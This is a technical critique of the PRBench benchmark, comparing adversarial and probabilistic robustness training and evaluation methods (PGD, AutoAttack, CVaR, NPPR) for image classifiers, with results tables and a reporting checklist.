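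The earlier paper's noise-training baseline is also suspiciously weak. It raised ProbAcc(0.01) by only 0.02 points over standard training, whereas PRBench's corruption training with uniform noise raised it by about five points, from 89.82% to 94.90%. The implementation or settings must differ, and a weak baseline would exaggerate CVaR's advantage over simple noise training.

Robey and colleagues describe their algorithm as requiring considerably less computation than adversarial training. In PRBench's timings, however, CVaR takes 61 seconds per epoch and PGD takes 30. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many random samples and attack steps each method uses, so any claim about it should state both numbers.

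Zhang and colleagues make the same criticisms of PRASS and AT-PR. PRBench compares AT-PR with six adversarial methods but doesn't score PRASS separately. The comparison isn't independent, because five of PRBench's eight authors also worked on AT-PR, and both papers have the same first author.

### PRBench's models and training recipe

The latest version of PRBench has 229 trained models, and the first versions had 222. Later work cites it as a paper at KDD 2026, a data-mining conference. The models cover MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and four other datasets:

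- CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Both have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.
- CINIC-10 has ten classes like CIFAR-10, but more images, some of them from the large photograph collection ImageNet.
- TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.
- ImageNet-50 has 50 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels, but only 2,500 test images.

The study covers ten architectures, ranging from 1.1 million to 307 million parameters. Five are convolutional networks: a four-layer network for MNIST, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and WideResNet-28-10. The other five are transformers, three sizes of ViT and two of DeiT. Only the transformers start from pre-trained weights, so pre-training could explain a difference between the two groups.

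Zhang and colleagues count 13 training methods, but the groups they list add up to 12: standard training, six adversarial methods, corruption training with three kinds of noise, CVaR and AT-PR. The thirteenth may be the faster variant of TRADES that they test as a case study.

PRBench does not test every method on every dataset and architecture. In the version with 222 models, AT-PR is used only with three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The transformers are trained only on CIFAR-10, and none of them use CVaR, AT-PR or ALP. An average over all of a method's models therefore covers harder tasks for some methods than for others, so it is safer to compare methods on the same dataset and network.

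All models use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0035. Training lasts 100 epochs, or 200 on ImageNet-50. The learning rate starts at 0.01 and falls by a factor of ten at epochs 75 and 90. The perturbation radius is 8/255 (0.3 on MNIST), attacks take ten steps, and CVaR uses 20 samples per image. The experiments ran on four NVIDIA H100 processors.

A shared recipe prevents one method from winning because of a better learning rate or more epochs, but it may suit some methods better than others. Zhang and colleagues mostly took the remaining settings from the original papers without retuning them. Computing time also differs between methods trained for the same number of epochs. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 100 epochs take about 5 minutes with corruption training, 50 minutes with PGD and nearly four and a half hours with AT-PR. The benchmark can't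 show how much corruption training would gain from a larger network or a longer run if it were given as much computing time as PGD.

With this recipe, PRBench may not have tested CVaR at its best. Robey and colleagues tuned CVaR's most important setting, the tail fraction ρ, but PRBench's list of settings gives no value for it. PRBench's CVaR network has a clean accuracy of 89.91% on CIFAR-10, almost four points lower than the original network's. It correctly classifies 33.45% of test images under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 0.71% under the PGD attack in the original paper.

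### What PRBench measures

To measure AR, Zhang and colleagues run PGD with 10 and with 20 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack with 20 steps, and AutoAttack. All four are white-box attacks, which can use the model's parameters and gradients. The evaluation settings don't list an attack radius, but the PGD-trained ResNet-18 scores 49.46% on CIFAR-10, close to the 47.07% that Robey and colleagues measured at 8/255. This suggests that PRBench uses the training radius.

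To measure PR, PRBench draws 100 random perturbations of each test image and records how often the prediction stays correct. It uses four radii: 0.03 (8/255, the training radius), 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12. The largest is almost four times the training radius, so it tests robustness to larger perturbations than those used in training. On MNIST, the radii are 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45. The noise is uniform by default, but PRBench also tests standard training, corruption training and PGD under Gaussian and Laplace noise.

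ProbAcc uses the noise at radius 0.03 and three tolerance levels, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. At the strictest level, an image passes if at most one of its 100 sampled perturbations causes an error. Both PR metrics leave out images that the model misclassifies without noise.

Zhang and colleagues report the generalisation gap for AR under 20-step PGD and for PR at each radius. They also report training time per epoch and combine their measures into a composite score.

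### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Gaps are in percentage points, times are in seconds per epoch, and all other values are percentages. PR and ProbAcc use uniform noise, and the PR gap is for radius 0.03. A dash marks a value the paper does not report.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AR, PGD-20 | AR, AutoAttack | PR, 0.03 | PR, 0.08 | PR, 0.12 | ProbAcc(0.05) | AR gap | PR gap | Time |
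|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (ERM) | 94.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 76.19 | 47.07 | 93.48 | 0.00 | 6.24 | 3 |
| Corruption, uniform | 94.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 99.12 | 90.92 | 70.48 | 97.02 | 0.04 | 4.83 | 3 |
| Corruption, Gaussian | 93.32 | – | – | 99.41 | 96.22 | 85.32 | – | – | 5.69 | – |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 33.45 | 0.00 | 98.67 | 87.75 | 68.27 | 95.49 | 1.13 | 3.90 | 61 |
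| AT-PR | 86.35 | 46.53 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 98.13 | 95.46 | 98.82 | 27.43 | 11.69 | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 49.46 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 97.89 | 94.85 | 98.73 | 25.02 | 11.40 | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 53.15 | 48.99 | 99.55 | 97.74 | 94.55 | 98.68 | 16.12 | 10.29 | 25 |
| MART | 82.26 | 53.84 | 46.94 | 99.56 | 97.40 | 93.93 | 98.58 | 17.40 | 6.84 | 22 |
| ALP | 73.98 | 54.08 | 48.41 | 99.27 | 96.73 | 93.24 | 98.29 | 8.44 | 5.26 | 36 |
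| CLP | 81.47 | 53.34 | 49.05 | 99.53 | 97.61 | 94.54 | 98.52 | 15.32 | 8.05 | 36 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 48.43 | 44.77 | 99.63 | 97.86 | 94.72 | 98.73 | 14.57 | 7.28 | 27 |

At the training radius, every method does well on PR. Out of 1,000 random perturbations of correctly classified images, about 24 cause an error after standard training, 9 after corruption training with uniform noise, 6 with Gaussian noise and 4 after PGD. Gaussian corruption training scores slightly higher than ALP. The methods differ clearly only when the noise is stronger than any used in training. At radius 0.12, PGD has a PR of 94.85%, compared with 70.48% for uniform corruption training.

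Switching from uniform to Gaussian training noise raises the PR of corruption training at radius 0.12 by almost 15 points, which closes about 60% of its gap with PGD. This is probably because PRBench's Gaussian noise is harsher at the same nominal radius. At radius 0.03, the standard model's PR is 96.16% under Gaussian noise and 97.64% under uniform noise. The paper's main results table includes only the uniform version, so it makes risk-based training look weaker than it can be.

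CVaR does worse than uniform corruption on clean accuracy and on every PR measure in the table, and takes 20 times as long. Robey and colleagues, however, found a large advantage for CVaR over training on noisy images. Until somebody explains why the results differ, neither is good evidence about whether training on the tail helps.

KL-PGD is the most informative of the adversarial methods because it differs from PGD only in the search and from TRADES only in the training loss. Compared with PGD, it gains 3.7 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.6 points of AR under AutoAttack, which fits the earlier argument that its search is gentler on images the model already gets wrong. Compared with TRADES, it gains 4.2 points of clean accuracy and loses 4.2 points of AR. On this dataset, changing the search therefore gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and AR than changing the loss.

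Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because each cell holds one figure with no spread over repeated training runs. The case study on faster TRADES training gives a second set of figures for ordinary TRADES on the same dataset and network. Clean accuracy is identical, so this is probably a second evaluation of the same model, but AR under PGD-20 is 52.71% instead of 53.15%, and the PR gap is 9.62 points instead of 10.29. Retraining the model could change the figures more. The 0.05-point difference in PR between AT-PR and PGD at radius 0.03 is far too small to rank the two methods.

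The training times also need care, because TRADES and MART run faster than PGD in PRBench despite requiring slightly more passes through the network. Implementation details therefore account for some of the differences, but AT-PR takes more than five times as long as PGD because it runs five searches per image.

### What Zhang and colleagues conclude

Zhang and colleagues mainly conclude that adversarial training raises both AR and PR, and usually raises PR more than methods designed to do so. They describe the improvement in PR as "free", since it comes with training for AR. Risk-based training, which targets PR, leaves AR near zero under strong attacks. They also find that the advantage of adversarial training extends to other noise distributions. At radius 0.12, the PGD-trained model has a PR of 91.54% under Gaussian noise, compared with 70.46% for a model trained on Gaussian noise.

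"Free" means that a team already training for AR gets PR without extra effort. For a team that only wants PR, PGD training takes ten times as long as corruption training and lowers clean accuracy by about ten points.

PRBench's second conclusion is that PR-targeted methods keep more clean accuracy and have consistently smaller generalisation gaps. A theoretical analysis supports the claim about gaps for the risk-based methods. In the CIFAR-10 table, both claims fit corruption training and CVaR much better than AT-PR, which has the largest gaps of all and lower clean accuracy than KL-PGD. The claim about gaps has exceptions even for the risk-based methods. ALP has a smaller PR gap than Gaussian corruption. The faster TRADES variant, which filters the training data with a method by Chen and Lee, has a PR gap of 4.57 points in one configuration, below the 4.83 of uniform corruption.

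Zhang and colleagues see AT-PR as the best balance of clean accuracy, AR and PR, apart from its training time. On their figures, KL-PGD is a strong rival, with higher clean accuracy, slightly higher AR, about half the AR gap and a sixth of the training time. AT-PR leads on PR by less than one point, even at radius 0.12.

From these findings, PRBench proposes the "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate PR-targeted training methods, because strong adversarial training already raises PR so much. An appendix cautions that this hypothesis is based on a pattern observed under the study's own evaluation setting and does not mean that PR-targeted methods are obsolete everywhere. It is stated boldly to encourage others to confirm or refute it. PRBench still recommends that researchers put more effort into versatile adversarial methods, such as KL-PGD and AT-PR, than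 into methods that aim only at PR.

The recommendation shows that the hypothesis is narrower than it seems. AT-PR targets PR, but Zhang and colleagues count its high PR as support for the hypothesis because it searches for adversarial examples. If every PR-targeted method with such a search counts as adversarial training, only methods that train on random noise can provide evidence against the hypothesis. The benchmark includes only two kinds of these methods, and CVaR, the one with the more elaborate objective, may not have been run with its best settings.

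## Measuring robustness with attacks and with random samples

The definitions of AR and PR cover every perturbation in the ball, which is too many to test. In practice, researchers estimate AR by using an attack to search for the worst perturbation, and PR by testing a random sample. A weak attack always makes a model look more robust than it is, and may do so for one training method but not another. A random sample can overestimate or underestimate PR, but its error is easy to calculate, and choosing which noise to sample is harder.

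### A failed attack proves little

If an attack finds a perturbation in the ball that changes the label, this proves that the image is not robust. If it finds none, either none exists or the attack missed it. The share of tested images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true AR for the tested set. Counting only the images that also survive a second attack can lower this share but never raise it.

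PGD-k runs the search used in adversarial training for k steps on the finished model. With too few steps, it doesn't reach the worst perturbation. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, counting only images that the model classified correctly without noise. The model still classified about 3% of these correctly after three steps of PGD, 0.05% after ten, and none after AutoAttack.

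Rerunning the attack with more steps is a quick way to check whether its search has converged. When Zhang and colleagues went from ten steps to twenty on their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, its score fell only from 50.86% to 49.46%, so the search had nearly converged. On SVHN, the same change cut the score of a CVaR-trained network from 31.81% to 13.15%. A score that is still falling that fast is a poor estimate of the true AR, which AutoAttack showed was at most 0.78% for this network.

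Extra attack steps don't always help, though. The loss that an attack tries to raise can matter as much as the number of steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast single-step method had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

### Cross-entropy and the Carlini–Wagner loss

PGD normally raises the cross-entropy, whose gradient almost vanishes when the model is very confident. If the logits for three classes are 20, 0 and 0, with the true class first, the true label's probability is about 0.999999996, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient alone would not weaken the attack. But the rounding removes the part of the gradient that would lower the true label's logit, so PGD follows only the part that would raise the other logits.

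Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack uses a loss without this weakness. As *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes it, the original attack looks for the smallest perturbation, in the ordinary Euclidean sense, that causes an error. Its loss compares two logits, where z_k is the logit of label k:

$$L_{CW}(x+\delta, y) = \max_{k \ne y} z_k(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)$$

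This margin is positive when the model is wrong and negative otherwise. Its gradient with respect to the two logits does not depend on how confident the model is. Many evaluations run PGD on this margin inside the usual ball instead of searching for the smallest perturbation. PRBench's 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack probably does the same, although the paper does not give the details.

CVaR training shows how much the loss can matter. These are PRBench's scores for CVaR-trained networks, in percent of all test images:

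| Dataset and network | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 41.79 | 33.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CINIC-10, ResNet-18 | 24.97 | 20.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CINIC-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 25.53 | 19.57 | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 31.81 | 13.15 | 5.22 | 0.78 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 32.26 | 16.97 | 4.06 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 9.45 | 6.95 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
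| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

CVaR gives the CIFAR-10 network no adversarial robustness. A 20-step attack on a different loss found harmful perturbations that PGD-20 had missed in the same ball. Someone who tested the network only with PGD-20 would wrongly conclude that CVaR provides two thirds of the adversarial robustness of PGD training, with six points more clean accuracy.

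This pattern usually indicates gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead an attack although the model remains vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues report the gap without explaining it, so rounding may or may not be the cause. Robey and colleagues' CVaR network scored 0.71% under PGD. Whatever the cause of the gap, PRBench's network scored higher because PGD works less well on it, not because it is more robust.

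The choice of attack also changes the ranking of the adversarial methods. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, MART beats PGD training by 4.4 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack, where it drops from second place to fourth. On SVHN with the same network, CLP comes first under PGD-20 with 54.72% but third under AutoAttack with 44.66%, behind ALP and KL-PGD. PGD training loses less than four points between the two attacks on SVHN, so an evaluation that stopped at PGD-20 would overstate CLP's robustness far more than PGD training's.

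### AutoAttack and the RobustBench rules

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove such choices from the evaluator's hands. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks, which work as follows:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best perturbation so far.
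- Targeted Auto-PGD pushes the image toward one chosen wrong label at a time, using a loss called the difference of logits ratio.
- Targeted FAB ("fast adaptive boundary") looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. The attack succeeds if that perturbation fits in the ball.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

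An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. In its untargeted form, the difference of logits ratio divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

$$DLR(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k\ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If the logits are 4, 3 and 1 and the true class has the logit 4, the loss is −1/3. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the model much more confident but doesn't change the loss, so overconfidence alone cannot make the attack fail.

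According to the literature review *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 published defences and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still described AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

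RobustBench is a public leaderboard with fixed datasets, norms and radii, such as an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The most reliable test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which an expert designs against that defence. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised because each one is different. RobustBench's maintainers argue that a fixed set of attacks is accurate enough in most cases if the benchmark restricts which models it admits. A model's gradients must generally be nonzero, its output must always be the same for the same input, and it must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules exclude defences that defeat gradient-based attacks without making the model more robust. The maintainers still welcome adaptive attacks and update a model's listed robust accuracy when one lowers it.

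All the training methods in this comparison change only the parameters of an ordinary network, so their models normally satisfy these rules. AutoAttack is a sensible default for them.

### Where AutoAttack is unreliable

The clearest failures involve defences that the rules exclude. Purification defences clean up an image before classifying it, often with random steps. *Auto-ART* cites work by Kassis and colleagues showing that earlier evaluations overstated the robustness of diffusion-based purification because they ran one random trial per image and used faulty gradients through the random steps. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and reconstruct the image. One of them, Hyperprior, looked robust because its gradients were masked, but its accuracy collapsed when adaptive attacks got around the masking.

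Attacks can also fail on ordinary networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked image classifiers for voting ballots with a radius of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image, so every model should score 0%. On a small ResNet-20, PGD, Auto-PGD and a version of PGD with momentum all failed to reduce accuracy to 0% when they used the cross-entropy loss, and the momentum attack left 16% of images correctly classified on one dataset. AutoAttack has some protection against this failure because two of its attacks use other losses and one uses no gradients. But a group that runs only its first component to save time loses that protection.

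TRADES needs particular care. *Auto-ART* reports that Li and colleagues found it can mask gradients under some combinations of batch size, penalty weight and learning rate. In PRBench, the TRADES-trained ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 4.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, about the same gap as for CLP, but on SVHN the gap is 8.8 points. Mild masking would explain the larger gap on SVHN, but so would an evaluation step size too small for the search to converge.

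*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats two older criticisms of AutoAttack, that its perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability affects realism but doesn't weaken the bound, since a detectable perturbation inside the ball still counts. The dependence on resolution is a reason not to compare AR between datasets with different image sizes.

A few checks catch most failures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports each of the four attacks separately and confirms that robust accuracy falls as the radius or the number of steps grows. It also states that Square Attack should be the weakest of the four, because the others use gradients. If Square Attack does best, the gradients are probably misleading. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025)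 runs AutoAttack at radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, which also shows whether the ranking of two methods changes between small and large perturbations.

Even a perfect attack leaves sampling error, because the test images are a sample. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±3 points for a model with an AR near 50%. The margin would be about ±1 point with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and about ±2 points with the 2,500 of ImageNet-50. When two models are tested on the same images, counting the images that only one of them classifies correctly under attack gives a more precise comparison.

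### Estimating PR and ProbAcc from random samples

Estimating PR takes no search. The program draws N perturbations for each of M test images and counts correct predictions:

$$\widehat{PR}(x_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{f(x_i+\delta_{ij})=y_i\},\qquad \widehat{PR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\widehat{PR}(x_i)$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on random draws. ProbAcc applies a threshold to each image before averaging:

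$$\widehat{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\{\widehat{PR}(x_i)\ge 1-\rho\}$$

In PRBench, N = 100 and M is the number of images that the model classifies correctly without noise. The next section discusses this choice of M.

For average PR, 100 draws per image are enough. A CIFAR-10 model with 94.85% clean accuracy is tested on nearly a million draws, so the errors in the estimates for individual images almost cancel. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of test images. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so the standard error is at most 0.16 percentage points for PRBench's 97.64% under standard training and at most 0.07 for its 99.63% under PGD training. Wang and colleagues evaluated each of their classifiers ten times with Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise, and the standard deviations were all below 0.1 points.

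Even so, the differences among the best methods at the training radius are about the same size as these errors. PRBench's six adversarial methods and AT-PR all score between 99.27% and 99.68%, and five of the seven are within 0.13 percentage points of one another.

ProbAcc needs more draws because each image must pass or fail on its own sample. At ρ = 0.01 and N = 100, an image passes if at most one draw causes an error. If its true PR is 0.98, twice the permitted failure rate, the chance of passing is

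$$0.98^{100} + 100 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{99} \approx 0.13 + 0.27 = 0.40$$

The table gives the chance of passing the 0.99 threshold for other images, with 100 draws and with 1,000.

| True PR of the image | Should it pass? | Passes with 100 draws | Passes with 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | Yes | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 0.995 | Yes | 91% | 99% |
| 0.99 | Yes, just | 74% | 58% |
| 0.98 | No | 40% | 1% |
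| 0.97 | No | 19% | Almost 0% |
| 0.95 | No | 4% | Almost 0% |

Whether these errors raise or lower a model's ProbAcc depends on how many of its images have failure rates on each side of the threshold. The errors have less effect at looser thresholds. With 100 draws, an image with twice the permitted failure rate passes about 6% of the time at ρ = 0.05 and 0.6% at ρ = 0.1.

With so few draws, it also matters whether the definition uses ≥ or >. PRBench requires an image's PR to be at least 1 − ρ in its formula but greater than 1 − ρ in its text, so two groups following the paper could get different results. If PR must be greater than 1 − ρ, an image with one error in 100 draws fails at ρ = 0.01, and the image with a true PR of 0.98 passes 13% of the time instead of 40%.

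Zhang and colleagues write that more than 97% of the test images have a PR above 99% after adversarial training. This is a reasonable estimate for the whole dataset, but it doesn't guarantee the PR of any particular image. If an image has one error in 100 draws, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its PR is above 95.3%. If it has no errors, that bound rises to 97.0%.

To show with 95% confidence that an image's PR exceeds 0.99, the draws must be numerous enough that an image at exactly 0.99 would survive them all less than 5% of the time:

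$$0.99^{N} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

299 draws are enough if none produces an error, but 473 are needed if one does. In general, the number of error-free draws needed is about three divided by the failure rate in question.

A test with 299 draws and no permitted errors suits a safety case, where wrongly approving an image is the more serious mistake. It estimates ProbAcc poorly because it rejects too many good images. For example, an image with a true PR of 0.995 passes only 22% of the time. To rank methods, it is better to keep the original rule and use about 1,000 draws per image. On CIFAR-10 this takes up to ten million forward passes, the same number as in 200 passes through the training set, but no backward passes.

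### Estimating very rare failures

Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If one perturbation in a million causes an error, estimating that rate to within 10% takes about 100 million draws. Average PR seldom requires measuring rates this low, because a few fragile images account for most of the failures. But a manufacturer does need to measure them when it must show that a particular failure is rarer than a stated limit.

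Webb and colleagues solved the problem with multilevel splitting, a method that Kahn and Harris described in 1951. It replaces one very unlikely event with a chain of moderately unlikely ones. The margin between the best wrong logit and the true logit provides the steps, because it shows how close a perturbation comes to causing an error:

1. The program draws, say, 1,000 perturbations from the noise distribution and computes the margin for each.
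2. It sets a level at the margin that only the worst 10% reach, and discards the rest.
3. It copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again, then moves each copy randomly, accepting only moves that respect the noise distribution and stay at or above the level.
4. It repeats the last two steps with higher and higher levels until the level reaches zero, where the prediction becomes wrong.

The failure probability is the product of the shares that survive each level. If 10% survive each of six levels, it is one in a million, and the program estimates it with a few thousand perturbations plus the random moves between levels. These moves are the weak point, because if they are too short, the copies stay near their originals and the program can miss a separate region of errors.

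Multilevel splitting only needs the model's outputs. Later estimators by Tit and colleagues also use its gradients, which show which changes bring an image closer to an error, so fewer moves are wasted. Wang and colleagues describe these white-box estimators as more efficient. Unlike an attack, which uses gradients to find a single failure, these estimators have to estimate the probability of failure, so they must still weight or accept samples according to the noise distribution.

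### Equal radius does not mean equal noise

A radius of γ limits the change to any pixel, but it does not fix how strong the noise is. Uniform noise between −γ and γ has a standard deviation of 0.58γ. For Gaussian noise, the final standard deviation depends on the initial one and on how the program handles values beyond the limit. Drawing with a standard deviation of γ and moving every value beyond the limit back to it gives 0.72γ, while redrawing those values gives 0.54γ. Starting with a standard deviation of γ/3 gives about 0.33γ, because hardly any value exceeds the limit. All three are "Gaussian noise of radius γ", but the mean squared change, or energy, of the first is more than four times that of the last.

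PRBench's paper specifies only that the noise stays inside the radius. Its results, however, fit the first version closely. With Gaussian noise clipped in this way, a radius of 0.08 gives the same standard deviation as uniform noise with a radius of 0.0995. Laplace noise with a scale of γ, also clipped at the limit, would match uniform noise with a radius of 0.1007. If only the standard deviation mattered, both should produce nearly the same PR as uniform noise at 0.10. PRBench's figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent, show that they do:

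| Training | Uniform, 0.08 | Gaussian, 0.08 | Laplace, 0.08 | Uniform, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.19 | 61.88 | 60.98 | 61.65 |
| Corruption, uniform | 90.92 | 82.46 | 81.85 | 82.32 |
| Corruption, Gaussian | 96.22 | 92.23 | 91.91 | 92.14 |
| PGD | 97.89 | 96.68 | 96.59 | 96.59 |

The linear classifier from the first section suggests why. When thousands of pixels change independently, the shift in a score is the sum of thousands of small effects, so its distribution depends almost entirely on their total variance and hardly at all on the shape of each effect's distribution.

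Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage of adversarial training extends to other noise distributions. But testing with clipped Gaussian or Laplace noise is almost the same as testing with uniform noise at a radius about 25% larger, so their finding in effect covers one kind of noise at slightly different strengths. To test whether a ranking holds under a real change of distribution, an evaluator would need noise that affects neighbouring pixels together, such as blur, or changes of colour and lighting.

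### Choosing a radius

The methods differ clearly in PR only beyond the training radius, but this is not a good reason to prefer the largest radius, which tests robustness to much stronger noise. Uniform noise of radius 0.03 has a standard deviation of about 4 grey levels out of 255, compared with about 18 at radius 0.12. Measurements are needed to show whether a camera ever produces independent noise that strong, and PRBench has none for its larger radii.

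Changing the radius can also reverse a ranking. On MNIST at the training radius of 0.3, all six adversarial methods have a higher PR than CVaR, though every score is above 99.7%. At 0.45, CVaR has the highest PR at 98.53%, compared with 97.78% for PGD and 93.00% for MART. Reporting only the largest radius would therefore lead to a different recommendation than reporting only the smallest.

The same radius also isn't comparable across datasets. At a radius of 0.12, the PR of a ResNet-18 with standard training is 47.07% on CIFAR-10, 69.34% on TinyImageNet and 87.46% on ImageNet-50. The images get larger in that order, and independent noise cancels more completely over more pixels, which probably explains part of the increase. Other properties of the data clearly matter too, because PR is 1.31% on CINIC-10, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's.

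The best radius matches the noise expected in the application. An engineer can photograph a still scene many times, measure how much each pixel varies, and set the radius or standard deviation accordingly. Without such measurements, a curve of probabilistic robustness against noise strength is more informative than a single value, and it shows where the curves for two methods cross.

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

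Every earlier PR method assumes a known noise distribution, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in conference slides from 2026. Their alternative, the lowest PR over a set 𝒫 of permitted distributions, dates from November 2025 and is called non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR):

$$NPPR(x,y) = \inf_{\omega\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big]$$

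The estimate comes from training a second, small network to produce harmful noise while the classifier stays fixed. The noise is drawn from a Gaussian mixture, a combination of K bell-shaped distributions, each with its own mean, spread and weight. The program draws a coarse pattern from the mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, and squeezes it into the ball. Training lowers the margin between the true logit and the highest wrong one, using only training images that the classifier gets right. After training, the program draws fresh noise for the test images and counts correct predictions, as in an ordinary estimate of PR.

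There are four versions. The noise can be the same for every image, or it can depend on the true label, on the image, or on both. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with K = 7, the results in percent are:

| Measure | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR, uniform noise | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| NPPR, same noise for every image | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| NPPR, depends on label | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
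| NPPR, depends on image | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
| NPPR, depends on both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| AR, ten-step PGD | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

At 8/255, a model that withstands 99.3% of uniform noise withstands only 86.5% of the most harmful noise the method found. The learned noise is more harmful because it is smooth across neighbouring pixels and can be centred on a harmful pattern, so its effects add up, while the effects of independent noise would cancel.

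The choice of distribution also changes which model ranks highest. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 has the highest PR of four networks under uniform noise (97.21%), and the ResNet-50 is third (94.94%). The ResNet-50 has the highest NPPR (86.84%), and the ResNet-18 is third (76.29%).

Like an attack, however, these estimates can overstate robustness, because the program has to search for the worst distribution and may search poorly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a mixture with a limited number of components covers only some distributions, so its lowest PR is at least as high as the true NPPR. With noise that depends on both label and image, the estimate at 16/255 was still falling at the largest mixture they tried, from 76.27% with seven components to 73.11% with twelve.

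The table also shows that the search failed to find the most damaging image-dependent noise. Noise that may depend on the image can also ignore it, so the best image-dependent noise must do at least as much damage as the best fixed noise. In the experiments it did less, 84.17% against 73.25%. These figures contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives more conservative values. The more flexible versions are evidently harder to train.

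Part of the ResNet-50's lead has a similar cause. The noise generator takes as input the features that a trained classifier, normally the one under test, extracts from each image. When Wang and colleagues used the ResNet-18's features to attack the ResNet-50, the ResNet-50's score fell from 86.81% to 80.12%, and its lead over the ResNet-18 shrank from more than ten points to about four. A fair comparison would test every model with several feature extractors and use each model's lowest score.

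NPPR is a promising stress test, but it can't yet be used to rank the methods compared here. None of the twelve classifiers in the main experiments scored above 0.02% under AutoAttack, so none had useful adversarial robustness, and the results can't show whether adversarial training keeps its advantage under learned noise. The choice of permitted distributions also needs justification. Sensor noise can depend on how dark an image is, but it is hard to see how it could depend on the label a person would give the image.

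### A checklist for reporting both measures

- For AR, state the norm, the radius, the number of test images, and each attack's loss, steps and step size.
- Run full AutoAttack on every model, and report its four attacks separately as well as together.
- Run PGD with more steps and with the Carlini–Wagner loss, and investigate any model whose score drops much more than the others'.
- Attack each model once with an unlimited radius. Anything above 0% means that the attack is failing.
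- For PR, give the noise distribution with its scale, what happens to values outside the ball, and the standard deviation that results.
- Report PR at several noise strengths, and say which of them has evidence from the intended use.
- State the number of draws per image. Use about 1,000 for ProbAcc(0.01), and say whether an image exactly at the threshold passes.
- Give confidence intervals for both measures, and don't rank methods whose differences are smaller than the error.
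- Include at least one kind of noise that affects neighbouring pixels together, since uniform, Gaussian and Laplace pixel noise can amount to the same test.

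## Clean accuracy and the choice of which test images to count

PRBench excludes images that a model misclassifies without noise when it computes PR and ProbAcc, but not when it computes AR. Each model's PR therefore comes from a different set of images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PR covers 9,485 of the 10,000 test images after standard training, 8,383 after PGD training and 7,398 after ALP.

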